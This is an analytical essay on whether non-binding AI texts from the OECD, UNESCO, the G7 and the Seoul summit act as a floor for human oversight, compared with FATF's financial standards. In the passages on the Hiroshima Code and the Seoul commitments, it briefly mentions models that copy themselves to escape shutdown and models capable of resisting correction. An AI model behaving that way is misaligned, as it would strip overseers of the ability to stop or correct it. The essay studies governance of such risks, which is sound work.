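# Can voluntary international AI standards stop governments from weakening human oversight?

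## What would it take for a non-binding text to act as a floor?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the power of a person or public body to understand, review, override or stop what an AI system does. Governments protect it mainly through law, for example by requiring an official to check an automated decision before it takes effect. Since 2019 most governments have also endorsed at least one international text that sets out similar expectations without creating a legal duty. Four such texts have drawn broad support from governments or from AI companies:

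- the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies;
- the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture;
- the Hiroshima Code, a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7 group of large industrial democracies;
- the Seoul commitments, which AI companies made at a summit in South Korea.

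Voluntary standards cannot stop a parliament from repealing a statute. But a government that has endorsed one may find it awkward to go below what it promised. How much that awkwardness deters it depends on how strong the pressure is to weaken oversight.

### Why a government might cut oversight

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the reasoning behind such cuts the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its premise is that the country that first builds the most capable systems will keep its lead and can then write the rules for everyone else. If so, delays for safety checks help the rival, and the risks of skipping them are acceptable until the race is over. A government that accepts the premise may cut oversight it values because it expects the rival to cut its own. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with less oversight than either would have chosen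 without the race.

Abiri thinks a lead gained by dropping safeguards would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Even if that is right, the pressure to drop them remains, since it comes from what governments believe about the race.

Companies add to the pressure on governments. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, argue that governments use AI rules to promote national interests while companies act strategically, sometimes by trying to capture the rules. They expect countries with similar interests to form clubs with harmonised rules, but they think the high stakes will make wider agreement difficult. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, one participant wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation.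 This is a single anonymous comment, but it is consistent with the submissions Abiri collects from 2025, when the US government asked for advice on its AI plans. Google called for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models, and OpenAI warned that state rules could undermine national security.

Oversight can also weaken while the rules stay the same. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms that replace human managers with AI because holding back "courts immediate economic disadvantage", and governments that come to rely on automated defence because a force without it would lose. Keeping human operators may even look irresponsible from a national security perspective, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about public administration, where oversight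 boards could survive but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and might need more AI to review them. These are forecasts rather than findings, but they describe how a government could keep all its promises about legislation and still have officials who cannot follow the systems they supervise.

A loosening is easier to observe. It is a legal act: the repeal, delay, narrowing or waiver of a rule that required human oversight.

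A floor is a minimum level of human oversight that a government that endorsed it maintains even under competitive pressure. It could hold if rivals accept the same minimum and trust one another to keep it, because cutting oversight would then no longer look like self-defence. That trust requires a way to check compliance, which is one reason it matters who reports under the four texts. A floor could also hold for one government alone, whatever its rivals do, if breaking a public promise would lose it enough support among voters or allies. In both cases, the level of the minimum matters. States that disagree may settle on whatever the least protective of them already does, and a minimum that low would never restrain any of them.

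### Four texts without legal force

Soft law means an agreed international text that states expectations but creates no legal obligation. OECD Recommendations bind no one, whereas OECD Decisions bind every member country except those that abstain when the OECD Council adopts them. The AI Principles are in a Recommendation, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD describes a Recommendation in the accompanying notes as "a political commitment" and expects Adherents to "do their best" to implement it. An Adherent is a state, or the EU, that has formally endorsed the text, whether or not it belongs to the OECD.

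UNESCO's definition of a recommendation adds procedure but no further obligation. *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a working paper for the experts who drafted UNESCO's AI text, quotes the agency's rules. Under these rules, the General Conference, UNESCO's highest governing body, formulates principles and norms and invites member states to take whatever legislative or other steps they need to apply them. States do not ratify the result, though UNESCO invites them to report on it, generally every four years. The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the General Conference adopted in November 2021, recommends that states apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis".

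Doing one's best is a loose standard, so a government that repeals an oversight rule can maintain that it is still trying. It can also cite the OECD Recommendation, which advises governments to adapt their regulation "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments fall outside both organisations' categories. They also address a different audience than the OECD and UNESCO texts do.

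| Text | Date | Author | Who endorsed it | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised November 2023 and May 2024 | OECD Council | 47 Adherents | States, and everyone who develops, deploys or operates AI |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | UNESCO General Conference | UNESCO's 193 member states at the time | States first, with guidance for everyone involved with AI |
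| Hiroshima Code | October 2023 | G7 | G7 leaders | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Companies, with the UK and South Korean governments announcing them | 16 companies at first, 20 organisations later | The companies themselves |

The endorsements do not all carry the same weight. In May 2019, Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported that the OECD text had 42 signatories, including the United States but not China. The OECD has since counted 47. A month after the signing, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's, a weaker commitment than adhering to the OECD text itself. UNESCO's text has the most endorsements. All 193 member states adopted it, according to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*, by the New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO. The United States was not among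 them because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023.

In the Hiroshima Code, governments endorsed a list of actions for AI developers. The G7 leaders "welcome" the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and call on organisations developing advanced AI to commit to it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* leaves each jurisdiction free to take its own approach to implementation, and the only legal duty in it for states is to obey international human rights law, which already binds them. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) that a wider Friends Group had 66 members by March 2026, but it describes them as supporting the "spirit" of the process, which falls short of endorsing the code.

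Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, names 16 of them, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. Each undertook to publish a safety framework by the following summit in France, setting out which AI risks it would find intolerable and what it would do on reaching them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a system at all if no safeguard could reduce its risks enough. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), added further organisations in February 2025, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the total at 20. Governments signed a separate general declaration on AI co-operation at Seoul, which is easy to confuse with the company commitments. The Australian government's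 *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the EU as parties to it.

Only the OECD and UNESCO texts contain substantial advice to governments about their own rules. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments could indirectly restrain a government, for example if ministers cited them to defend a domestic law. Ministers could equally use them as an excuse to drop the law, arguing that companies have already made promises.

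### Three kinds of human oversight

"Human oversight" covers several different powers, and a government can weaken one while leaving the others alone.

The most familiar form of human oversight is the review of single decisions. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan or a welfare agency's system stops a payment, the person affected can ask a human to look at the case again. The OECD Principles call for information that lets people challenge an output that has harmed them.

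Override lets an operator take manual control of a whole system, switch it off or withdraw it from service, whether or not anyone has complained about a particular result. When the OECD revised its Principles in 2024, it added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm.

Public control is the power to decide whether anyone may use a system for a given purpose. Legislatures and regulators hold this power, and voters exercise it through them. A city council exercises it by barring the police from using facial recognition. UNESCO presents its Recommendation as offering societies "a basis to accept or reject AI technologies", which is closer to public control than to the other two.

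A government that stops requiring licences before companies release AI products gives up some public control, but a loan applicant keeps the right of appeal. It could also abolish that appeal while regulators keep the power to ban the product. A provision on review therefore does not protect against a loss of public control. The OECD Principles also call for a "capacity for human agency and oversight", but this wording is so broad that a government could claim to honour it with any one of the three kinds of oversight.

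### Testing for restraint

To show that one of the four texts held a government back in a particular case, three conditions have to be met.

1. *Coverage.* The text covers the change in question, including the kind of oversight at stake.
2. *Endorsement.* The government concerned had endorsed the text.
3. *Effect.* The record shows that the text altered the decision, so that the government dropped, narrowed or delayed a loosening at least partly because of it.

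A case counts as a restraint if it meets all three conditions: coverage, endorsement and effect. Anyone can check the first two by reading documents. Effect is much harder to establish, and China's rules on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) show why.

In July 2023 Beijing issued interim measures that dropped an earlier draft's blanket requirement for licensing before release and its clause on the accuracy of output. The measures kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content rules. China had endorsed the UNESCO Recommendation, and licensing is a form of public control, though dropping the requirement was not strictly a loosening because it had never come into force. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Recommendation helped to save the parts that survived. Abiri, who links the easing to the AI race, notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque and that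 scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

More open governments publish records of hearings, consultation responses and drafts, but only once somebody has made a proposal. An official who reads the OECD Principles and decides not to draft a repeal because it would embarrass the minister may leave no document at all. If a non-binding text worked well as a floor, most of its successes would be of this kind, whereas each failure would leave a repealed or weakened rule that anyone could find. A count of known cases will therefore overrepresent failures.

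Observers can just as easily credit a text with preventing every loosening of oversight that did not happen. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state-level AI regulation, but Congress did not enact the moratorium. The United States had signed the OECD Principles six years earlier. However, a proposal can fail for many reasons unrelated to the OECD, such as resistance from the states or a shortage of votes, and the sequence of events alone does not show whether the Principles played a part.

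Better evidence would be a minister or legislator citing the text as a reason not to weaken oversight, or a draft that changes after someone invokes it. A comparison might also help, if a government that endorsed the text kept its oversight intact while a similar government that hadn't endorsed it weakened its own. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence. The OECD says that the EU, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use its definition of an AI system or its account of the system's lifecycle, which shows influence on drafting but not restraint. The OECD's 2024 review, which found the Recommendation a "significant and useful international reference" for national policy, has the same limitation, because governments can consult a reference without following it.

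Even a well-documented case of a text restraining a government would not be enough to make that text a floor. A minister might cite the OECD Principles as a reason to narrow a repeal of oversight rules and still carry out half of it. The text would have had an effect, but oversight would still have weakened. A floor has to hold every time a government is under pressure to go below it, so one clear breach by an endorsing government is stronger evidence against a floor than one case of restraint is for it.

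## What do the four texts say about human oversight?

A text can restrain a government only if its wording covers the oversight that the government wants to weaken. The four texts differ widely on this. UNESCO's member states agreed that a human should take the final decision in several situations. OECD governments agreed on general wording that leaves most of the judgement to whoever applies it. The G7 and the companies at Seoul wrote mainly about the safety of the most advanced models, and neither of their texts contains the word "oversight".

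### What the OECD changed in 2024

Clause 1.2(b) of the OECD Principles applies to "AI actors", a term that includes any organisation or person that deploys or operates an AI system. A bank that buys a credit-scoring tool is an AI actor, and so is a ministry that uses software to sort visa applications. The OECD asks AI actors to adopt "mechanisms and safeguards, such as capacity for human agency and oversight".

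In the OECD's original 2019 text, the same clause had "capacity for human determination" instead. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) lists the replacement among the amendments, but the OECD's own summary of the revision leaves it out. The OECD defines neither phrase. In ordinary English, to determine a matter is to decide it, whereas a person can oversee a system by watching its error rates without deciding any cases. If governments read the words that way, the revision made it easier for them to replace case-by-case decisions with general monitoring. The revision also extended the clause to cover risks from misuse and from uses that the designers did not intend.

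In both versions, human involvement is only an example of a safeguard. The words "such as" let an AI actor choose a different one, for instance a second program that checks the first program's results.

The OECD added clause 1.4(b), on override, in 2024. The mechanisms it calls for should also work on systems that merely behave in undesired ways. The OECD's background notes describe override "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so a system that shuts itself down automatically would arguably comply. The clause also doesn't specify who should provide the mechanisms, whereas the clauses on accountability name AI actors.

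The revision also affected people who want to contest a result. In 2019 the OECD wanted them to be able to do so using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The current text still calls for information to support a challenge, but the plain-language explanation is now in a separate item about understanding the output, and AI actors should provide it only "where feasible and useful". Giardini and Fritz describe the explanation as moving from understanding to challenging, which is the reverse of the actual change. The OECD does not ask for a human to hear the challenge in either version.

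Most of these provisions are qualified. Safeguards should be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of the art", and override mechanisms should exist "as appropriate". Some flexibility is unavoidable, since a spam filter needs less supervision than software that advises judges on sentencing. But the OECD doesn't say who decides what is appropriate. A tax authority could argue that spot checks are enough because it sends out too many assessments for staff to check each one. Under the phrase "state of the art", an AI actor might have to adopt better monitoring tools as they become available, or it might argue that no existing method lets a person follow how a large model reached its answer.

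*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents this flexibility as a strength because governments with different cultures and economies can adapt the Principles "at a manageable pace". According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a legal commentary, how far AI actors have to comply depends on each Adherent's approach. A government that wants to cut oversight therefore also decides how much oversight the Principles require from its own agencies and companies. It could lower the requirement and call the lower level appropriate.

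The OECD also makes five recommendations on national policy, but none of them mentions human oversight. Clauses 1.2(b) and 1.4(b) apply to governments only because governments are generally expected to "promote and implement" the Principles, and because they are AI actors when their own departments use AI.

### Where UNESCO wants a human to decide

UNESCO's Recommendation has a section called "Human oversight and determination" (paragraphs 35 and 36). Under paragraph 35, member states should ensure that a person or an existing legal entity can always be held responsible for any stage of an AI system's life. UNESCO concludes from this that human oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, though again only "as appropriate". This suggests public control, but a government could satisfy the paragraph by making a minister responsible for a system that nobody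 reviews.

Under paragraph 36, people may sometimes choose to rely on AI because it works well, but the decision to cede control "in limited contexts" remains a human one, and an AI system can never take over ultimate responsibility. A cabinet vote to automate a service would be such a decision, so the paragraph limits how widely governments may hand over control but does not require a person to be involved in each case. Its last sentence sets a stricter standard, that people should not, "as a rule," cede life-and-death decisions to AI. UNESCO does not list the exceptions that "as a rule" permits. The sentence does not appear in the 2020 draft by UNESCO's expert group.

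Paragraph 26 is about how to choose an AI method, but it contains UNESCO's broadest rule on human decisions. The 2020 draft called for "final human determination" only in life-and-death decisions. Global Partners Digital (GPD), an advocacy group that followed the negotiations, objected in April 2021 that this was "a very narrow set of circumstances". It wanted a human to have the final say, or at least to be available, whenever an AI decision seriously affected someone's human rights, such as the sentencing of a convicted person. The version that states adopted in November covers any decision whose impact is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", which would probably include a prison sentence. It also rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, even under human supervision.

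GPD was still not satisfied, and argued in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021) that a human should be involved wherever an AI decision might have legal effects or serious consequences for human rights. GPD quoted only the life-and-death sentence from paragraph 36 and did not discuss the wider wording of paragraph 26. Even so, its standard would cover much more than UNESCO's does. For example, it would cover a refused building permit, which has legal effects even though an official can reverse it the next day.

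The provision closest to a right of human review is in paragraph 38, under the heading of transparency. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can "review and correct the decision". UNESCO applies this to companies as well as public institutions. The power to correct the decision matters because without it, an agency could satisfy the paragraph with a helpline that only explains refusals. But the review happens after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. UNESCO sets no deadline for the review and does not ask anyone to suspend the decision in the meantime.

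Changes during drafting both strengthened and weakened paragraph 38. The 2020 draft gave people "the right to be aware" that an algorithm was making a decision about them and let them ask for an explanation, but it gave them no staff member to appeal to. The final text adds one. However, UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that states agreed to drop the language of rights from the provisions on access to information and on being informed about algorithms. The paragraph now says that people "should be fully informed", without the word "right", which might have helped a claimant in court.

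UNESCO's strictest wording is in its chapter on health. Under paragraph 123(e), states should regulate medical AI so that final decisions on diagnosis and treatment are "taken always by humans", although AI may assist. The paragraph does not qualify this with "as appropriate" or "as a rule". A government that allowed an AI system to diagnose patients and prescribe drugs without a clinician would plainly go against it. The word "final" is the weak point, because a doctor who approves an AI system's recommendations every few seconds is formally taking the final decision each time, and UNESCO does not specify how much time or information the doctor should have.

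Paragraph 127, in the same chapter, covers AI systems that imitate people or animals, such as chatbots. Users should be able to tell what they are dealing with, refuse the interaction and "request human intervention". This would help someone stuck with an automated assistant, but not someone whose application a program rejected without any conversation.

Several other paragraphs concern public bodies. In paragraph 57, UNESCO recommends that public authorities assess whether they should use AI for a task at all, and prohibit any use that would violate the state's human rights obligations. This is a fairly direct form of public control, although the government is assessing itself. Paragraph 63 calls for human oversight when courts use AI. Paragraph 68 advises states not to give AI systems legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties as a company does. UNESCO's rapporteur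 reports a strong consensus for keeping this advice to uphold human oversight, though Japan cautioned against closing the discussion permanently.

One reason so many governments agreed to wording more specific than the OECD's may be that they knew it would not bind them. Experts from 102 member states took part in the negotiations and worked through more than 300 amendments between the two formal sessions. Russia proposed the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Several states thought it unnecessary, since a recommendation is voluntary anyway, but they accepted it. When the delegates then debated what to expect of businesses, they agreed not to weaken the text too much, partly because it was now explicitly voluntary. They had used a similar argument to turn down a request by Russia and Iran to mention domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data.

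That bargain makes the Recommendation harder to interpret as a minimum standard. The delegates kept the strict wording because nobody would have to comply with it, so the wording is a poor guide to how much oversight their governments were willing to maintain under pressure.

### What the G7 and the companies offer instead

The Hiroshima Code consists of 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They should:

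1. identify, test for and reduce risks before and after release;
2. watch for vulnerabilities and misuse once a system is in use;
3. publish what each system can and cannot do;
4. share information about risks and incidents;
5. adopt and disclose risk management policies;
6. protect their models against theft and insider threats;
7. help users to recognise AI-generated content;
8. prioritise safety research;
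9. prioritise systems that address problems such as climate change and disease;
10. support international technical standards;
11. manage training data properly and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's actions include no right to human review of a decision and no request that developers or their customers provide one. The G7 based the code on the Hiroshima Process guiding principles, which have the same 11 headings. Those principles also contain no duty of human review, although the G7 intended them for all AI actors "when and as applicable", including those that only use advanced AI.

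The first action comes closest to addressing human oversight. It includes tests by independent outsiders and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The G7 lists risks to which developers should devote attention "as appropriate". These include AI that helps people build weapons, AI that interferes with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Self-replication matters for override because switching off one copy of a model does not stop copies running elsewhere. A test that detects this ability before release could therefore keep override possible, but it would not guarantee that anyone has the authority to override the model.

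Publishing a system's limits also helps people understand it, which is part of oversight. *Governing agentic AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI site, says that companies reporting on how they follow the code now describe how they govern AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Outsiders can learn about a company's controls from these reports, but they don't gain any control themselves.

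The G7 asks organisations to follow the code's actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". It therefore did not intend the code as a permanent substitute for law, and a minister who cited the code as a reason to have no domestic rules would have to ignore that wording.

The eight numbered paragraphs of the Seoul commitments concern only "severe risks" from frontier AI. The text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under paragraphs I to V, according to the copy in AGORA, a company assesses the risks of a model throughout its life, sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explains how it chose them. It then describes the safeguards that will keep the model below the thresholds, and what it will do if they fail. Paragraph VI adds internal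 responsibilities and resources, and paragraphs VII and VIII deal with transparency.

A threshold can be based on what a model can do, on an estimate of risk, or on the setting in which people use the model. One company might rule out any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Another might set a numerical limit on the probability of a disaster. The signatories agreed that "it should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes their commitments more exact than the Hiroshima Code's request for attention to similar dangers.

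### Does a promise to stop count as oversight?

The strongest promise in the four texts is in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, where the companies promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Prize winner, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt their models.

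An executive who cancels a dangerous model is a person stopping an AI system, so the promise fits the definition of human oversight. It is a form of override that could apply much earlier than the OECD's version, before the model has harmed anyone or is even finished. If a model became capable enough to resist correction, stopping it in advance might be the only kind of override that still worked.

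However, the company that made the model sets the thresholds, measures the risks and may continue only if it judges that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". It also loses money if it stops. Its home government may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". Under paragraph VIII, the company should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the companies had agreed to coordinate with governments and others in defining the thresholds, which is firmer than the wording they signed. A company may also revise its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains why.

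The promise therefore leaves oversight to the developer. It gives regulators no power to halt a model and voters no say in where the threshold lies. Governments could change this by setting the thresholds themselves. In a separate statement at the Seoul summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help in building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That agreement did not give any government a veto over a model.

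Nor does the promise restrain governments directly, since one of them could repeal every AI law it has without anyone breaking it.

### A welfare agency stops reviewing refusals

Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to assess applications for housing benefit. The law requires a caseworker to check every refusal before the agency sends it. To save money, the government repeals that requirement, and the system starts issuing refusals on its own. This loosening removes human review of individual decisions. The country has endorsed the OECD and UNESCO texts, belongs to the G7 and is home to a company that signed the Seoul commitments.

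Under the OECD Principles, the agency is an AI actor because it operates the system. A critic could argue that the agency has given up its "capacity for human agency and oversight". The government would reply that managers still monitor the refusal rate and can switch the system off, which also satisfies clause 1.4(b). It could add that individual checks are not "appropriate to the context" when the agency handles thousands of claims a week. Clause 1.3 requires the refusal letter to contain enough information for the applicant to challenge it, but a second automated system could decide the challenge. The critic would have had a somewhat better case under the 2019 wording, which referred to "human determination", since nobody at the agency determines these refusals any longer. The government could still have replied that the words "such as" made human determination only one example of a safeguard.

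Under UNESCO's paragraph 26, one question is whether a refusal is difficult to reverse. The government would say it is not, because the agency can pay arrears if it made a mistake, but a tenant who has lost her home in the meantime would disagree. UNESCO leaves open whether to judge reversibility by the payment or by the refusal's effects on the person. The government could also defend itself under paragraph 36, since ministers made a human decision to cede control in one limited context.

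Paragraph 38 is harder to evade. The repeal is compatible with it if the agency keeps an official who can hear complaints and overturn refusals, even though most applicants may never complain. If the agency abolishes that post as well, applicants no longer have a staff member able to "review and correct the decision", and the government has clearly fallen below what it endorsed. UNESCO also names welfare in paragraph 62, which recommends that oversight authorities monitor the social and economic impact of AI in sensitive public services. Such an authority might find that the system was wrongly refusing disabled applicants, but the paragraph gives it no power to bring the caseworkers back. GPD's proposed standard would have settled the matter, because a refusal of benefit has legal effects whether or not anyone can reverse it.

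The Hiroshima Code would have little effect because the agency did not develop an advanced AI system, and its software may be a simple scoring model, which the code does not cover. If the agency had built its system on a large commercial model, the developer should, under the code, have tested that model for harmful bias and published the uses for which it is unsuitable. The developer might have warned against automated benefit refusals, but the code would not oblige the agency to follow that warning.

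The Seoul commitments do not cover this case. Companies set their thresholds for severe risks, and a wrongly refused housing benefit, though serious for the tenant, falls far short of those. The company could so keep all its commitments even if the agency dismissed its last caseworker.

The table compares the texts' provisions on oversight. Precision refers to how easily an outsider could tell that somebody had gone against the text.

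| Text | Addressee | Type of oversight | Precision | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | AI actors, including public bodies that use AI; states should promote and implement the Principles | Override, plus a general capacity for oversight; people can challenge outputs, but not necessarily before a human | Low | Broad: "as appropriate", "appropriate to the context" |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Mainly states, with some provisions for companies | Review, final human decisions and some public control | High for diagnosis and treatment; medium for review by a staff member; low for public oversight | None for diagnosis and treatment; "as a rule" for life-and-death decisions; states may cede control in "limited contexts" |
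| Hiroshima Code | Developers of the most advanced AI | None directly; testing and disclosure can support override | Medium for testing and disclosure; no standard for oversight | Broad: "as appropriate", "where feasible" |
| Seoul commitments | The companies that signed | Override by the developer | Medium: a clear duty to stop, but at a threshold that the company sets | Companies can revise their approach if they explain why; risks that are not severe fall outside the text |

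## When have non-binding standards restrained governments in other fields?

In finance, some standards have greatly changed national law despite having no more legal force than UNESCO's Recommendation. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), set up by the G7 countries in 1989, issues Recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. It is a 65-person body in Paris, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, yet dozens of governments have rewritten their criminal law to meet its standards. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. Its standards have had less success, and the United States, the EU and the UK have spent years postponing parts of the latest package.

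### How pressure builds without a legal duty

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) distinguish three components of legal force: how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how far states have delegated its interpretation and enforcement to a third party. Hard law is strong on all three, and an arrangement becomes softer as any of them weakens. A non-binding text can therefore still be precise and have an outside body check how states apply it. Governments often prefer softer arrangements, which are easier to agree on and require them to give up less sovereignty.

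Pressure on a government usually starts with an outside assessment. Suppose a country's criminal code does not ban funding terrorists. Its own ministry might call the code adequate, but a foreign prosecutor who reads it will notice the gap. The prosecutor needs a precise standard to measure the code against, because it is hard to fault a country for failing to do what is "appropriate".

Publishing the assessment involves people outside the ministry. In *Politics by number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons studied the US government's annual report on human trafficking, which grades other countries' efforts to stop it. Countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also when they were on its watch list. They interpret this as the effect of social pressure, although countries with the lowest grade can also lose American aid. In *Introduction: The Power of Global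 Performance Indicators* (2019), they add that ratings attract attention from domestic and foreign groups as well as senior officials.

A bad rating can also cost money. Banks that know little about a country may use its rating to judge the risk of customers there. If the rating is bad, they may charge those customers more, delay their payments or close their accounts. The organisation that issued the rating doesn't need the power to impose penalties itself. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She argues that it works when the organisation is a credible judge of policy and the countries it monitors compete for capital.

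*Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports that businesses and civil society groups sometimes cited the prospect of such losses to press governments to comply with FATF's standards. Governments used the same argument to weaken opposition to stricter laws. A non-binding standard can thus help both ministers who want to keep a rule and campaigners trying to stop a minister from dropping one.

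Learning can change policy even when standards carry no penalty. Officials who inspect another country's system, or have to explain their own to foreign colleagues, may decide that a rule is worth having and want to keep it even if nobody is watching. But this effect is hard to document, and an official who believes in a rule can still lose the argument to a colleague who thinks a rival gains by doing without it.

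### What a FATF listing does to legislation

FATF backs its Recommendations with inspections. A team of about five experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement, studies a country's system and then visits for around ten working days. At least 27 weeks later, FATF's members discuss the team's report at a plenary meeting. The country can dispute the draft, but the plenary decides what the final version contains (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*).

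FATF may put a country with too many failing marks on its "grey list", which it updates every February, June and October. The country then works with FATF to fix "strategic deficiencies" under closer monitoring, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Grey-listing does not restrict any transactions. FATF has a separate black list for countries that do not cooperate, and it has asked its members to take countermeasures against two of them, Iran and North Korea.

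In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, the year before FATF introduced this system, and that more than 100 had them some six years later. Almost every listed country had such a law within five years, compared with around 25 percent of unlisted ones. Overall, listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, whereas about a fifth of the countries that FATF never listed did.

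FATF chose these countries because they had the worst gaps, and it told them what to fix, so some would probably have improved anyway. But the timing suggests that the list mattered. In September 2001, the UN Security Council had already passed a legally binding resolution ordering all states to criminalise terrorist financing. Many governments passed laws soon afterwards, but Morse says these had big gaps. Strong laws spread only once FATF was publicly naming the countries that lacked them. FATF's non-binding standard, backed by the list, achieved more than the binding resolution had on its own.

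Morse also traces how the list affected domestic politics. In many listed countries, the banking association was the first to warn the government and lobby for the new law, even though banks rarely ask for more regulation. Countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. In the Philippines, companies that transfer migrant workers' earnings home pushed for reform because listing made their business more expensive. Turkey, a FATF member, held out until FATF threatened to suspend it.

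Countries can pass strong laws without enforcing them well. FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, gives more weight to whether the laws work in practice. Listing a country can also do harm, because banks sometimes stop serving poor countries altogether, and people there lose access to the financial system.

### Does the money really leave?

Morse's explanation requires banks and investors to react to the list. Researchers have tested whether they do, with conflicting results.

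Morse found a large fall in cross-border bank lending to listed countries. The economists Kida and Paetzold looked at all kinds of capital in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They used lasso, a machine-learning technique, to choose which other influences to control for, such as US interest rates or a country's credit rating. Lagarda and Verastegui combined a similar method with a comparison of flows just before and just after FATF published each decision. The timing matters because investors often see a listing coming and withdraw early.

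Devin Case-Ruchala and Mark Nance re-examined Morse's result in International Studies Quarterly (2024). Missing data on control variables had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. When they removed the controls but kept the same sample, the estimate barely changed. Removing the controls also let them use a larger sample, and in that sample the effect almost disappeared.

| Study | Sample | Estimated effect of listing |
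|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank lending fell by about 15 percent |
| Kida and Paetzold | 89 mostly emerging and developing countries, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 135 countries, 47 of them listed | Bank lending fell by about 2 percent, which was not statistically significant |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, mostly 2005–2022 | Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

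Case-Ruchala and Nance also ran a model designed for countries that join a list at different times, and again found no significant effect. But this estimate is too imprecise to show that listing is harmless. Its margin of error runs from a fall in lending of about a third to a rise of about a quarter, which includes the fall that Morse reported. Lagarda and Verastegui's results point to a real loss, though much smaller than the one Kida and Paetzold reported, and they found that only 40 to 70 percent of it was reversed after a country left the list.

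Governments may respond to the threat whatever its true size. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed specialists who help banks screen customers, and learned that FATF's list is one of dozens or even hundreds that banks consult. Many banks also buy detailed data on individual clients, which tells them more than a country's rating does. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that governments comply partly from a fear of financial harm that the evidence does not support. If so, FATF's influence depends in large part on that fear, and could weaken if finance ministers lost it.

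### When a powerful government changes its mind

Nearly all of this research is about governments that added rules. A minimum standard has to stop governments from removing them, and there is less evidence that FATF has done that. FATF's influence is also uneven. According to Morse, Germany and Brazil, which FATF had not listed, were slower to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

The United States has gone further and reversed a reform. In 2016 FATF gave it a failing mark because the authorities could not readily find out who owned American companies. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 and required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury. The act lists compliance with international standards among its purposes, so FATF's text clearly influenced it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies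 and kept the requirement only for foreign ones.

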